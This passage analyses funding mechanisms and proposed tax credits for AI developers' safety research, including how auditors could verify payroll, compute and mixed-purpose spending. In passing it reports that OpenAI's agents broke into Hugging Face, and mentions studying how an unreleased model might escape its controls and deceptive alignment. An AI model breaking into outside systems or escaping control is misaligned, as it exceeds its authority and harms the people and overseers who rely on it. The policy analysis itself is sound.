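The theorem covers only contracts with one upfront payment and one success payment. It assumes that firms can pay their own costs until the reward arrives and that they earn nothing from success except the funder's payment. Rietzke and Chen (2016), in *Push or Pull?*, drop the last assumption and find that the best contract may include no success payment. In their model, the funder can see how much a researcher invests but not how hard she works, and she profits if the project succeeds. Suppose success is worth $500,000 to her, and better equipment raises the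 chance that hard work will succeed from 10 to 15 percent. Her expected reward for hard work then rises from $50,000 to $75,000 without any prize. A prize would also have to go to researchers whose projects are so good that they would have worked hard without it. A grant tied to investment, which resembles a match, may therefore be the better choice when recipients stand to gain enough from success themselves.

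### When the funder can define success

A funder can pay for results only if it can define success in advance and check for it later. In *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026) suggest that policymakers ask whether they can describe the problem, specify a successful solution and identify the most capable teams. The table lists the options they consider the best starting point in five cases.

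| What the funder can do | Suggested mechanisms |
|---|---|
| None of the three | Research tax credits, building up the field |
| Describe the problem only | A prize for the best entry |
| Describe the problem and identify teams | Research contracts, joint ventures, actively managed programmes |
| Describe the problem and specify a solution | Prizes for meeting a target, milestone payments, purchase commitments, payments per unit |
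| All three | Project grants, procurement contracts, loans |

Tax credits, the closest of these to an open-ended match, can be used in every case because the funder needs to know so little. A purchase commitment is a promise to subsidise or buy a product that doesn't exist yet. Donors made one worth $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines. The funder must specify what the vaccine has to do but doesn't need to know which company can make it. Clancy and colleagues use AI as an example of a case where specifying the product is difficult, because a policymaker may know that AI systems pose safety risks without being able to say what a verifiably safe system would look like.

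A vague target also lets the funder avoid paying by claiming that the result falls short. Firms that foresee this will invest less. If the target is precise but badly chosen, firms will meet it without solving the problem.

A capable firm with little cash may also be unable to wait years for payment. Milestone payments reduce this problem by rewarding intermediate steps. NASA's use of them to develop private cargo spacecraft allowed less wealthy companies, including SpaceX, to take part.

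The funder must still decide how much to pay for success. The Center for Global Development notes that serious innovators won't enter if the payment is too small, while one that is too large wastes money. Funders have often relied on rough guides such as the revenues of similar products. So even a funder that doesn't check costs needs a rough idea of them.

### Rewarding honest opinions

Some questions can't be checked against a later result. For example, a funder can't pay experts according to whether their estimates of a catastrophe prove correct, because the catastrophe may never happen or may kill the people who would be paid. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, rewards answers without checking them against the facts. Respondents answer a question and also predict how others will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than respondents collectively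 predicted.

Suppose a funder asks experts whether they have seen warning signs of a certain kind of accident. The experts believe that 60 percent of them have seen signs if the danger is high, and 20 percent if it is low. Before considering their own evidence, they think high and low danger are equally likely. An expert who has seen a sign thinks high danger is more likely and predicts that 50 percent of experts will say yes. An expert who hasn't seen one predicts 33 percent.

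If the danger is high, 60 percent say yes, while the typical prediction is about 43 percent, so "yes" scores well. If it is low, only 20 percent say yes, while the typical prediction is about 36 percent, so "no" scores well. In the usual version, an answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. Experts then expect to score higher by telling the truth. One who has seen a sign expects 0.11 for saying yes and −0.19 for saying no, and one who hasn't expects 0.05 for saying no and −0.28 for saying yes.

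This works only if respondents expect most of the others to be honest. It also works better for evidence that many people have seen than for a secret that only one of them knows. If only one company knows about a near miss, it has little reason to expect its answer to be surprisingly common.

### Quadratic funding

With quadratic funding, several contributors help to decide how much public money each project receives. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in 2019. If contributors give c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives a total of

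(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²,

and the funder pays the difference between this total and the contributions. If four companies give $1 million each, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the funder pays $12 million. If one company gives $4 million, the project receives just that $4 million.

The formula gives each contributor its own match rate. Suppose one company gives $4 million and another gives $1 million. The total is (2 + 1)² = $9 million. At these amounts, one more dollar from the larger contributor raises the total by about $1.50, and one more from the smaller contributor raises it by about $3, so their match rates are 0.5 and 2.

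If each company has chosen the contribution that is best for itself, the funder can infer how much each values another dollar of funding. The larger contributor stops giving when $1.50 of extra funding is worth $1 to it, so it values another dollar at about 67 cents. The smaller one values it at 33 cents. Together they value it at exactly $1, so this is the right place to stop if nobody else benefits. Each match rate also equals the other company's benefit divided by the contributor's own, which is the rule given earlier for an efficient match. The funder didn't need to know either benefit in advance, but it still can't tell whether a company values funding highly because it has a large stake or because the work is cheap.

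The scheme fails if contributors can use false identities. If a company gives a project $4 million under one name, it gets no match, but if it splits the money equally among 100 invented contributors, the project receives $400 million.

### Trout's proposal for AI developers

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes using both methods with AI developers, to deal with disasters so large that no developer or insurer could pay for the damage. Developers who use more than a certain amount of computing to train a model would have to join a government insurance programme and pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely they are. The Bayesian truth serum would determine what respondents earn for their answers.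 Developers could then reveal how dangerous they think a system is without revealing its technical secrets.

A developer that must pay the fee has a reason to understate the risk. Trout suggests making the survey rewards large enough to outweigh this, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. The second option gives a developer a reason to exaggerate instead, because its answers would affect only its competitors' fees. Trout counts this rivalry as a defence against collusion, since each developer would gain by breaking an agreement to report low risks. But exaggerated estimates would also mislead the government, so the survey rewards would still have to outweigh the benefit of raising competitors' fees.

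To encourage honest answers, Trout would survey far more independent experts than developers, fine respondents who collude, and reward whistleblowers. He would also bar participants from privately surveying the experts just before the official survey, because they could then base their predictions on those results instead of their own evidence. Independent experts would help keep the answers honest, but they may know less about the newest systems than developers do.

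The insurance fees would help pay for safety research through quadratic funding. Developers and research institutions would propose projects, developers would contribute to the ones they found useful, and the government would top up the contributions. Developers would have a private stake in this research because safer systems should lower their fees. Trout thinks the projects would need little vetting because developers would not waste money on research that didn't reduce their fees. But research may also help a developer's products, and the government couldn't tell from a contribution which benefit the developer was paying for.

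Trout acknowledges that quadratic funding needs defences against collusion and false identities. Since there are only a few large AI developers, the government could probably check their identities, but the developers could also easily make deals with each other. Suppose two developers each have $4 million to spend, and each has a project that no one else values. If each funds only its own project, each project receives $4 million. If each instead gives $2 million to both projects, each project receives $8 million, and the government pays half of the total. Trout cites early studies that support both methods but says the methods need more testing.

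## Proposals to subsidise AI developers' safety spending

Trout proposes that the government add to what AI developers contribute to shared research. Other proposals would refund part of each developer's own safety spending through the tax system. In these proposals, the developer is the recipient and the tax authority is the funder.

### What a developer may know

Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on internal tests. Outsiders often can't see this information, and policymakers sometimes lack evidence they need as a result, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

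Some of a developer's private information is about costs. A developer that has tried to stop a model from deceiving its testers knows whether the work took two weeks or a year. For more exploratory research, the developer may not know the cost either, in which case a funder can't learn it by offering a menu of grants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that many experts doubt that refining current methods will be enough as systems become more capable, and that many argue for rethinking how to build them.

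A developer also knows more than outsiders do about the danger of its unreleased models, which can be more capable than its public ones. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that a model the company never releases does not go through the outside testing and scrutiny that come with a launch. Companies may become less willing to release models that speed up AI research, because their competitors would benefit. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call for non-public reports to regulators about internal models, though *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds it unclear what information developers should disclose.

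The third thing is how much harm the developer expects to pay for, which depends on its assets, its insurance and its lawyers' view of the law. As with the owners whose projects might damage their neighbours' property, a small safety budget may mean that the danger is small or that somebody else will bear the harm.

### A credit of 25 cents on the dollar

The most specific proposal is a two-page memo from 2025 by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. *AI Security Tax Incentive* calls for a 25 percent tax credit on qualifying investments in AI security research and responsible development. Like any such refund, the credit works as a match, here 33 cents for each dollar of the developer's own money.

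Eight kinds of research would qualify: governance, security against attacks, safety, bias and fairness, alignment with human values, transparency, data privacy, and human-AI collaboration. A developer would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year, publish its findings (with redactions for security), and keep a public policy on how it will manage risks as its models improve. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years.

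The list is broad, and some of it is close to ordinary product development. A developer that studies how office workers use its chatbot could call this research on human-AI collaboration. Every category earns the same 25 percent, so the credit gives a developer no reason to choose the work that matters most to outsiders over the work most useful to itself.

*AI Security Tax Incentives*, written by Haykel for the same organisation, illustrates the proposal with an imaginary developer that has a pre-tax income of $1 billion and $40 million of qualifying investments. The developer may treat a quarter of that investment, $10 million, as tax-exempt income. This is closer to a deduction than a credit. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, the exemption saves the developer $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of what it spent, while a true credit would reduce its tax bill by the whole $10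 million. The memo asks for a credit, so the calculations below assume a refund of 25 percent.

Haykel suggests that the credit could be refundable, transferable or tradeable for developers that make a loss and owe no tax. If such a developer sold its credits for 90 cents on the dollar, the government would still give up 25 cents for each dollar of research, but the developer would receive only 22.5 cents.

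The United States already has a general research credit, which also covers capability research. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* supports OpenAI's request to change the rules on rented computers so that companies could claim for computing capacity that a provider owns but reserves for them. Suppose the general credit refunded 10 percent of all research spending and the 25 percent safety credit were added to it. A dollar of capability research would then cost a developer 90 cents and a dollar of safety research 65 cents, compared with $1 and 75 cents without the general credit. The general credit would therefore barely change the relative price, and a developer may spend much of the saving on capability.

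### What last year's baseline does

The requirement to exceed last year's spending is a maintenance-of-effort rule. It could mean that the government pays 25 percent of the increase over last year, or that it pays 25 percent of all qualifying spending by any developer that exceeds last year's total. Haykel's example supports the second reading, since the developer gets a quarter of its whole $40 million, and Axios likewise describes the baseline as a condition for qualifying. But Haykel also writes that the rule stops the credit from subsidising existing investments, which would be true only under the first reading.

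If only the increase counts, a growing developer has very little reason to spend more. An extra dollar this year earns a credit of c, but it also raises next year's baseline by a dollar and so reduces next year's credit by c. With a discount rate of r, the net gain is

c − c/(1 + r) = c·r/(1 + r).

At a 25 percent credit and a 10 percent discount rate, this is about 2.3 cents per extra dollar spent. The same figure applies to a permanent increase. A developer that spends $1 million more every year gets a single $250,000 credit for extra spending with a present value of $11 million.

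The government would still pay out a good deal. A developer that raises its safety budget from $40 million to $60 million would collect $5 million, or 8 percent of what it spends, although its marginal incentive is only 2.3 percent. The marginal incentive would jump to 25 percent in the credit's final year, because spending that year would not raise any later baseline, so developers would have a reason to postpone safety work until then.

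If all spending counts, a growing developer gets the full 25 percent on each extra dollar, because it will exceed next year's baseline anyway. Much of the credit then pays for research the developer would have done without it.

The ranking of the two versions reverses for a developer with steady spending and a one-off project. Suppose it spends $40 million a year, plus the few dollars needed to stay above each baseline, and is considering a $60 million testing facility. If only the increase counts, the facility earns a $15 million credit. The higher baseline costs the developer almost nothing the next year, because it would have had almost no increase to claim for anyway. If all spending counts, the facility still adds $15 million to this year's credit, but next year the developer falls below its new baseline of $100 million and loses its usual $10 million credit. The net gain is about $5.9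 million after discounting next year's loss.

| Developer's plan | Real subsidy if only the increase counts | Real subsidy if all spending counts |
|---|---|---|
| Spending grows every year | 2.3% | 25% |
| Steady spending plus a one-off project | 25% | about 10% |

Neither version would tell the government much about costs. Under the spending formula used earlier, a subsidy of 2.3 percent raises a growing developer's spending by about 5 percent even if the elasticity is 2. That change would be too small to detect in a budget growing quickly for other reasons. A real subsidy of 25 percent would raise spending by 78 percent at the same elasticity, which would be easier to see, but the bill would still reflect a mixture of cost and stake, as it did for A and C.

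The government can also learn something from the threshold in the second version. A developer that spent $40 million last year pays a net $30 million if it spends just over $40 million this year, the same as if it spends $30 million and gets no credit. The last $10 million of research is therefore free, and no honest developer that can use the credit should choose a budget between $30 million and $40 million. If one did, the government could infer that it had no tax to offset, didn't want to publish, or hadn't noticed the offer, but not that its research was expensive. The menu for A and B separated them because both faced the same thresholds. Here each developer's threshold is its own past spending, so a developer with expensive research and a small past budget can qualify as easily as one with cheap research and a large past budget.

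### Taxes, penalties and rewards

The American law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel have proposed a wider set of tax measures. *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future* (2025) combines rewards for safety research, tax credits for customers who buy safe AI products, escalating tax penalties for developers that don't comply with safety standards, and public safety research paid for by the penalties. Their 2026 article in the SMU Law Review, *Racing to Safety*, proposes a credit for safety research, incentives for consumers, and a fund for public safety work that recaptures tax benefits from unsafe developers. They argue that the tax code can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, which matters to politicians who see AI as a race with China.

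The authors recognise that developers may present other work as safety work. According to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the 2025 paper, the authors would start with broad, verifiable categories of spending, such as staff training, alignment research and tests against attacks, and refine them later. They think waiting for perfect measures would only favour capability research. A summary on Arbel's website says they would also draw on the IRS's experience with research claims, require detailed documentation and use industry benchmarks. Britain's tax authority found errors in about half of small companies' research claims in 2021-22, despite its own long experience with such claims.

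Recapture has an advantage over the spending credit because it depends on what happens, not on the accounts. It could also help the government learn how dangerous a developer is, but only if the developer stood to lose far more than the credit. Suppose a developer can claim $10 million and must return it after a serious safety failure. It expects to return $200,000 if the chance of failure is 2 percent and $1 million if the chance is 10 percent, so it claims in both cases. To deter the more dangerous developer without deterring the safer one, the government would have to charge claimants between $100 million and $500 million after a failure. The penalties in the 2025 paper could be that large, but if they also applied to developers that hadn't claimed the credit, the government would learn nothing from the decision to claim. And no penalty works for a disaster that leaves the developer unable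 to pay.

The consumer credit would pay for a certified result. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) gives the example of a business choosing between two AI services, only one of which comes with a 10 percent tax credit. The government wouldn't need to see the developer's costs, and foreign developers would have a reason to qualify too. But someone would have to certify properties such as resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Arbel accepts that comprehensive criteria may not exist yet, and proposes starting with common-sense requirements and updating them at least once a year.

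Arbel argues more broadly that rewards are the only kind of regulation with much chance in Washington, and that they can make stricter rules easier to adopt later. His model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Hundreds of drugs for these diseases won approval in the following decades. Arbel notes that the companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed how they spent the next dollar. He expects the same at AI companies, where a credit would be tiny relative to the total budget but could still affect a research director's decision about the next team of engineers. The comparison is weaker for a funder that wants evidence of results. A drug regulator decides whether each new drug works, but scores on many AI safety benchmarks, as Arbel points out, rise as models become more capable, even if nobody has worked on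 safety.

He calls the difficulty of separating safety research from capability research the most serious objection to a subsidy. The plan includes attestation and audits, but he also doubts that developers would cheat. They already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so in his view it would be irrational to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy, especially when doing so would risk their reputations.

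This addresses only one kind of abuse. A developer can also profit from relabelling, without diverting any money. If it was already going to spend $100 million on making its model more reliable for paying customers, it can collect $25 million just by entering the work under "robustness" in its accounts. Chen and colleagues estimate that large Chinese manufacturers relabelled about a quarter of the research they reported, and those firms also had plenty of commercial reasons to invest. Reputation may deter an outright lie, but it is a weaker deterrent when the work is partly about safety.

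Arbel would add prizes and public rankings, because he thinks a laboratory can't consistently fake the achievement needed to come top. These also reward results, though in a different form, and they depend on the same benchmarks.

### What Congress has done

Axios reported in March 2025 that Americans for Responsible Innovation was about to lobby Republicans to include its proposed credit in that year's budget package. The resulting law, signed in July 2025, doesn't contain it. As of October 2026, Congress has not enacted a credit for AI developers' safety spending, and no member appears to have introduced one.

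Related bills would subsidise other things. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists the AI Workforce Training Act, which would refund 30 percent of what employers spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. The American Leadership in AI Act includes a 50 percent credit for training employees in cybersecurity. The AI Grand Challenges Act would come closest to paying for safety, since it allows prizes of at least $1 million for work on many subjects, including the safety and transparency of AI systems. A bill described in Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) would instead tax AI developers, at a rate that rises with unemployment.

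### Subsidies in a race

Economists and computer scientists have modelled how subsidies affect safety when developers compete. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, February 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In the model, a developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. If a disaster occurs, nobody wins and everyone bears a loss.

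In their model, a developer that puts Xₚ of its computing power into performance and Xₛ into safety achieves

performance = B·Xₚ^β
odds of avoiding disaster = A·Xₛ^α / performance^τ.

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, α and β measure how quickly the results grow with computing power, and τ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a developer doubles the computing power it uses for each task, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − τβ). If α = β = 0.5 and the developer starts with an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of four to one, doubling raises that chance to about 83 percent when τ = 0.5 and lowers it to about 74 percent when τ = 2. When developers are alike, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely exactly when τ is greater than α/β.

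The government in the model can't subsidise safety computing alone, because the developer can use the same chips for safety or for other work. A 25 percent safety credit would have the same problem unless the tax authority could tell the two uses apart. If developers could freely relabel other computing as safety work, the credit would become a discount on all computing power, and when τ is high it would make a disaster more likely.

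Jensen and colleagues also let the government in their model choose whom to subsidise. By giving one developer a large enough subsidy, the government can make the chance of disaster as low as it likes, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favoured one can focus on safety. This result assumes that the winner's reward is fixed, so a developer far ahead gains nothing from improving performance further. A small subsidy can do harm by intensifying the race.

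It is better for the government to subsidise a developer that believes safety is costly to achieve than a rival that thinks it is easy, if only the winner can cause a disaster and the developers' beliefs are far enough apart. When their beliefs differ only modestly, subsidising the developer that thinks safety is costly often reduces safety, and when every developer can cause a disaster, the result no longer holds in general. Beliefs about the cost of safety are separate from the loss a developer expects from a disaster, which is part of its private stake. In many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues examined, it is better to subsidise the developer that expects to lose less, because subsidising the more worried developer leads its rival to cut back on safety by more than the worried developer can make up for.

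So a funder that discovered each developer's stake wouldn't know whom to pay unless it also knew τ and who could cause a disaster. The claims are tentative because Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve the model with algebra. Instead, they computed the outcome for many combinations of numbers and checked that each claim held in all of them.

### Subsidies in a supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) looks at everyday errors instead of races and disasters. One provider sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency pays, not the provider. The provider and the firms can both reduce such errors by collecting more data for safety training. The provider invests first, then bargains with each firm over the access fee, and then the firms decide how much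 more to invest.

Each firm has a target amount of safety data and collects whatever the provider hasn't supplied. The provider's data suit each firm's needs less well than its own, so n items from the provider are worth only n^ρ of the firm's, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Suppose ρ is one half and each firm wants the equivalent of 1,000 of its own items. If the provider collects 250,000 items, they are worth 500 of each firm's own, so each firm collects another 500 itself.

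Under Tsoy's formulas, a 25 percent subsidy to the provider would raise its collection by 78 percent, to about 444,000 items. These would be worth as much to each firm as 667 of its own, so each firm would add only 333 and its total would still be 1,000. A funder that looked at the provider's accounts would see a large, real increase in safety spending, but customers would be no safer. Giving the same subsidy to the firms would work better, raising their target by about 15 percent if accident risk is inversely proportional to the amount of data. Subsidising the provider raises overall safety only when the provider already does so much that firms add nothing.

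Tsoy doesn't discuss what a regulator could infer from a provider's spending, but it follows from the formulas. With the same numbers, a provider whose data cost twice as much spends half as much on safety if its customers also do safety work, and about 26 percent more if they don't. So a regulator can't tell from a large safety budget whether a provider's data costs are low or high unless it knows whether the customers do safety work.

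In the model, audits that enforce a minimum level of safety and higher fines for accidents also increase investment, without a subsidy budget. But they reduce profits, and if the rules are too strict, the provider may leave the market or firms may stop using its AI model. Subsidies raise both safety and profits but need public money. A subsidy to the provider can also solve a problem among its customers, who would gain from jointly paying for safer models but can't because each bargains separately. Tsoy suggests recovering part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

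This comparison assumes perfect enforcement, with an audit that works at a fixed administrative cost and fines large enough to make everyone comply. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that additional safety data never make a model less useful, whereas a conflict between safety and usefulness is central to the race model.

Neither model treats costs as private information. In the race model, the government knows each developer's characteristics and can set a separate price for each one. Jensen and colleagues leave the case where developers conceal their preferences to future work. In Tsoy's model, everyone knows everyone's costs. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), model providers do have private information and the regulator designs a mechanism, but the paper is about regulation, not subsidies. A government could therefore use the two subsidy models to decide what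 to do with information about developers' costs, but it would have to get that information some other way.

### Few developers, mixed motives and small grants

The earlier menus relied on the funder knowing how common each type of recipient was. A country may have only five or six leading AI developers, and they differ in size, products, finances and beliefs about risk. If the funder misjudges one of them, the error affects a large part of its programme. It can't run a trial like the one in Yemen, and if it changes the credit for everyone at once, the effect will be hard to separate from those of new models and new investment. An auction with two or three serious bidders would be expensive. Large developers can pay large fines, which is an advantage in a recipient.

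A subsidy for safety work brings about little extra spending when the work also improves capability, because developers would do much of it anyway. Suppose a developer is considering three projects that cost $10 million each. The first would make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably, and is worth $12 million to the developer because customers want it. The second is a tool for inspecting the model's reasoning, worth $8 million because it also helps engineers find faults. The third is a study of how an unreleased model might escape its controls, worth $3 million. A 25 percent credit lowers the developer's cost to $7.5 million per project. This brings about the second project, but the funder also pays $2.5 million towards the first, which would have gone ahead anyway. The third would need a 70 percent credit, though it may be the one outsiders care about most.

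If publishing details of the inspection tool would cost the developer $1 million in lost advantage, the tool is worth only $7 million to the developer, and the credit no longer makes it worth building. But the credit may persuade the developer to publish the first project, provided that secrecy is worth less than $2.5 million. The government then gets no additional research, but other developers can use research that would have stayed private. This may be worth paying for, since *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives such spillovers as one reason to suspect that companies do too little exploratory safety research. Developers would still leave their most valuable secrets out of their claims.

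Arbel is right that a credit can matter even if it is tiny beside a developer's budget, because a developer considering one more project looks at the price of that project. But the invoice price may not be the real cost. Suppose an hour on a group of chips costs a developer $2 and would bring in $5 if capability researchers used it. A credit of 50 cents reduces the real cost of using the hour for safety from $5 to $4.50, so the subsidy is 10 percent rather than the 25 percent the invoice implies. The effective subsidy is also smaller if very few people can do the research, since part of the credit will then go into higher salaries for the same people.

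The source of the extra computing power also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a laboratory that can take it from customers or from capability research. In the model, the better source depends on how much of the laboratory's total computing power already goes to research. A tax credit pays the same 25 percent in either case, and the developer will take the computing power from whichever use it values less.

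## Whether an AI developer's safety spending can be checked

To claim a 25 percent credit, a developer would have to put a dollar figure on its safety work, and an auditor would have to decide whether to accept it. The developer could base the figure on the pay of its safety staff, the computing power they use, its contracts with outside testers, or the research it publishes. The auditor would need different records for each of these, and the developer could inflate each in different ways.

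### Counting people

Payroll records show whom a company employed and what it paid them, but not what they worked on. To find that out, an auditor would need timesheets or project records, such as logs of the code each person changed and the experiments they started, and enough expertise to understand them.

Job titles are a poor substitute for spending data. In March 2026, a Bloomberg Opinion column that appeared in Mint gave an outside estimate of the number of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies had declined to provide figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety, about 3 percent of more than 11,000 employees.

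The count could be too low or too high. It probably misses people whose public profiles don't mention safety. But Glass.ai also included anyone who might do safety work, such as people with the title "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and outsiders who collect rewards for finding bugs. An auditor checking a payroll claim would exclude the outsiders and question the others. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, but again declined to give their own. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" how many people there work on reducing risks from advanced AI.

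Anthropic has since moved more people to safety work. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive described several voluntary measures in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

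This would roughly double Anthropic's safety staff, going by Glass.ai's figure of 119. If many more people already did safety work, as Anthropic says, the proportional increase is smaller, and outsiders can't tell by how much. If each of 100 transferred employees costs $1 million a year, the transfer would add $100 million to the company's claim and $25 million to its credit without the company hiring anyone. The transfer may still be a real sacrifice, because those people could have been improving the next model. But the payroll would look the same if the company had only changed 100 job titles, so an auditor would have to compare what each person did before and after the move.

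The auditor would also need to know how long the reassigned staff stayed in their new roles. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* reports that Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. If the credit depended on headcount at the end of the year, a developer could move people in December and return them in January.

Payroll is also a poor guide to what the work achieves. According to Mint, one person wrote most of Anthropic's constitution, an 84-page set of guidelines for how its Claude models should behave. Payroll will also cover less of the work as developers hand research over to AI agents, whose cost would appear in the computing bill. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher.

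### Counting computing power

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers regularly publish how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also reported that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12 percent. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) as examples of what counted as safety.

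Anthropic calls the figures conservative because, when computing power advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that power as capability work. It also warns that computing power is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, since some safety research depends more on people than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

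Records from a single week could mislead a funder. Suppose a developer uses 20 percent of its research computing on safety during two weeks of testing before a launch, and 4 percent in every other week. Its average for the year is 4.6 percent, but a sample from a testing week would give a figure more than four times as high. The funder would need records for the whole year, or at least the right to choose the sample week after the year ends.

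OpenAI has published a figure for the computing power its safety monitoring uses, but it can't be compared with Anthropic's 6 percent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, describes a system the company introduced after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* explains that the 20 percent is relative to the computing power used by the monitored models. If those models used a tenth of OpenAI's total, monitoring them would take another 2 percent of the total. OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to watch its models after the break-in, so a credit for the monitoring might lead to little additional work.

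Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the records an auditor would need, though their aim is to verify limits on how much computing power developers devote to making models more capable. Each company would log its computing jobs, recording who started each one, which chips it used and for how long. For research jobs, the log would also identify the code and data, and link any work started by an AI agent to the job that launched the agent. The company would classify the jobs and publish the totals, along with descriptions of a random sample of projects that it had not counted as capability work. An outside auditor would then check them.

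Under such limits, a developer would be tempted to hide capability work by running it on chips that don't appear in the log. A match would instead tempt it to log more work as safety work. It could also overcharge for genuine safety work. If a safety team uses 10 million chip-hours on old chips that cost $1 an hour, but the company charges its average cost of $2, the claim rises from $10 million to $20 million. The team could also use chips that would otherwise have been idle, at almost no cost to the company. An auditor would therefore have to check prices and idle time as well as the purpose of each job.

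### Contracts and publications

Payments to outside testers are easier to check because the tester keeps its own records. The developer would need the tester's help to fake an invoice, which raises φ, the cost of adding a false dollar to the claim. But some of the money can still return to the developer, for example if the tester spends part of its fee on access to the developer's models.

Even if a contract is genuine, the evaluator may not be independent. Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary at the US Treasury, told AP that evaluators hired by AI companies may face undue pressure. A matching grant would pay part of the evaluators' fee, but the developer would still hire them. It would also encourage developers to outsource work, even when their own staff could do it better.

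Outsiders can judge whether a published paper is about safety, but they can't see what it cost. An auditor would have to trace the paper back to the staff and computing jobs that produced it. A developer could add a section on safety to a paper about a more capable model and claim the whole project's cost as safety spending. If the funder paid per paper, the developer could divide one project into several papers. A funder that counted only publications would miss work that developers keep secret for security reasons, such as a study of how to get around their own safeguards.

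### A training method with two purposes

Suppose a team spends $20 million a year on a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably. The model becomes less likely to exceed its authority, and customers will also pay more for it. Even with accurate records, the developer and the auditor still have to agree on how much of the cost was for safety.

The auditor and the developer could start by asking what each purpose would cost on its own. Suppose the developer could get all the commercial benefits for $17 million, or all the safety benefits for $14 million. If it would have done the commercial work anyway, safety adds $3 million, or 15 percent of the team's cost. If it would have done the safety work anyway, the commercial benefits add $6 million, which leaves $14 million, or 70 percent, for safety. The remaining $11 million serves both purposes. So even if the auditor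 and the developer agreed on all these costs, they could defend assigning any share from 15 to 70 percent to safety.

The next table shows how a 25 percent credit would affect the developer's decision if 0, 50 or 100 percent of the cost qualified. The last three columns show whether the work goes ahead, depending on what it is worth to the developer.

| Share that qualifies | Credit ($ million) | Developer's net cost ($ million) | Worth $24 million | Worth $18 million | Worth $16 million |
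|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | Yes | No | No |
| 50% | 2.5 | 17.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100% | 5 | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the method is worth $24 million to the developer, the credit leads to no additional work at any of these shares. If it is worth $16 million, the developer will do the work only if the whole cost qualifies. The auditor would need to know the developer's private stake to choose the right share, but the funder had hoped to learn that stake from the claim.

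The choice also changes the funder's estimate of the developer's stake. Suppose the developer spends another $40 million that everyone agrees is for safety. Its reported safety spending is then $40 million, $50 million or $60 million, depending on the choice, although it does the same work. If the funder uses the earlier spending formula with an elasticity of 2 and holds the cost type fixed, its estimate is 22 percent higher at $60 million than at $40 million.

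Dean and Larsen would count work with any benefit for capabilities as capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026) also prefer to err on the side of counting too much in their companion proposal, *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* Their definition has to work even if companies change or reframe their activities to get around it. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet their requirements, but they propose a narrower definition so that companies can use their remaining computing power for safety.

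This caution makes sense for a limit on capability research, but a subsidy that excluded all mixed work would not help the developer with the training method. The developer could set up separate safety and product teams for $31 million, or $27.5 million after a credit on the safety team, but keeping one team would cost only $20 million. It could then split that team on paper, book $14 million to safety and $6 million to product development, and collect a $3.5 million credit.

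A flat rule that counted half of all mixed work would be simple, but it would reward developers for adding a little safety work to large commercial projects. Adding a $1 million safety test to a $100 million project could earn a credit of more than $12 million. Counting all mixed work in full would double that credit.

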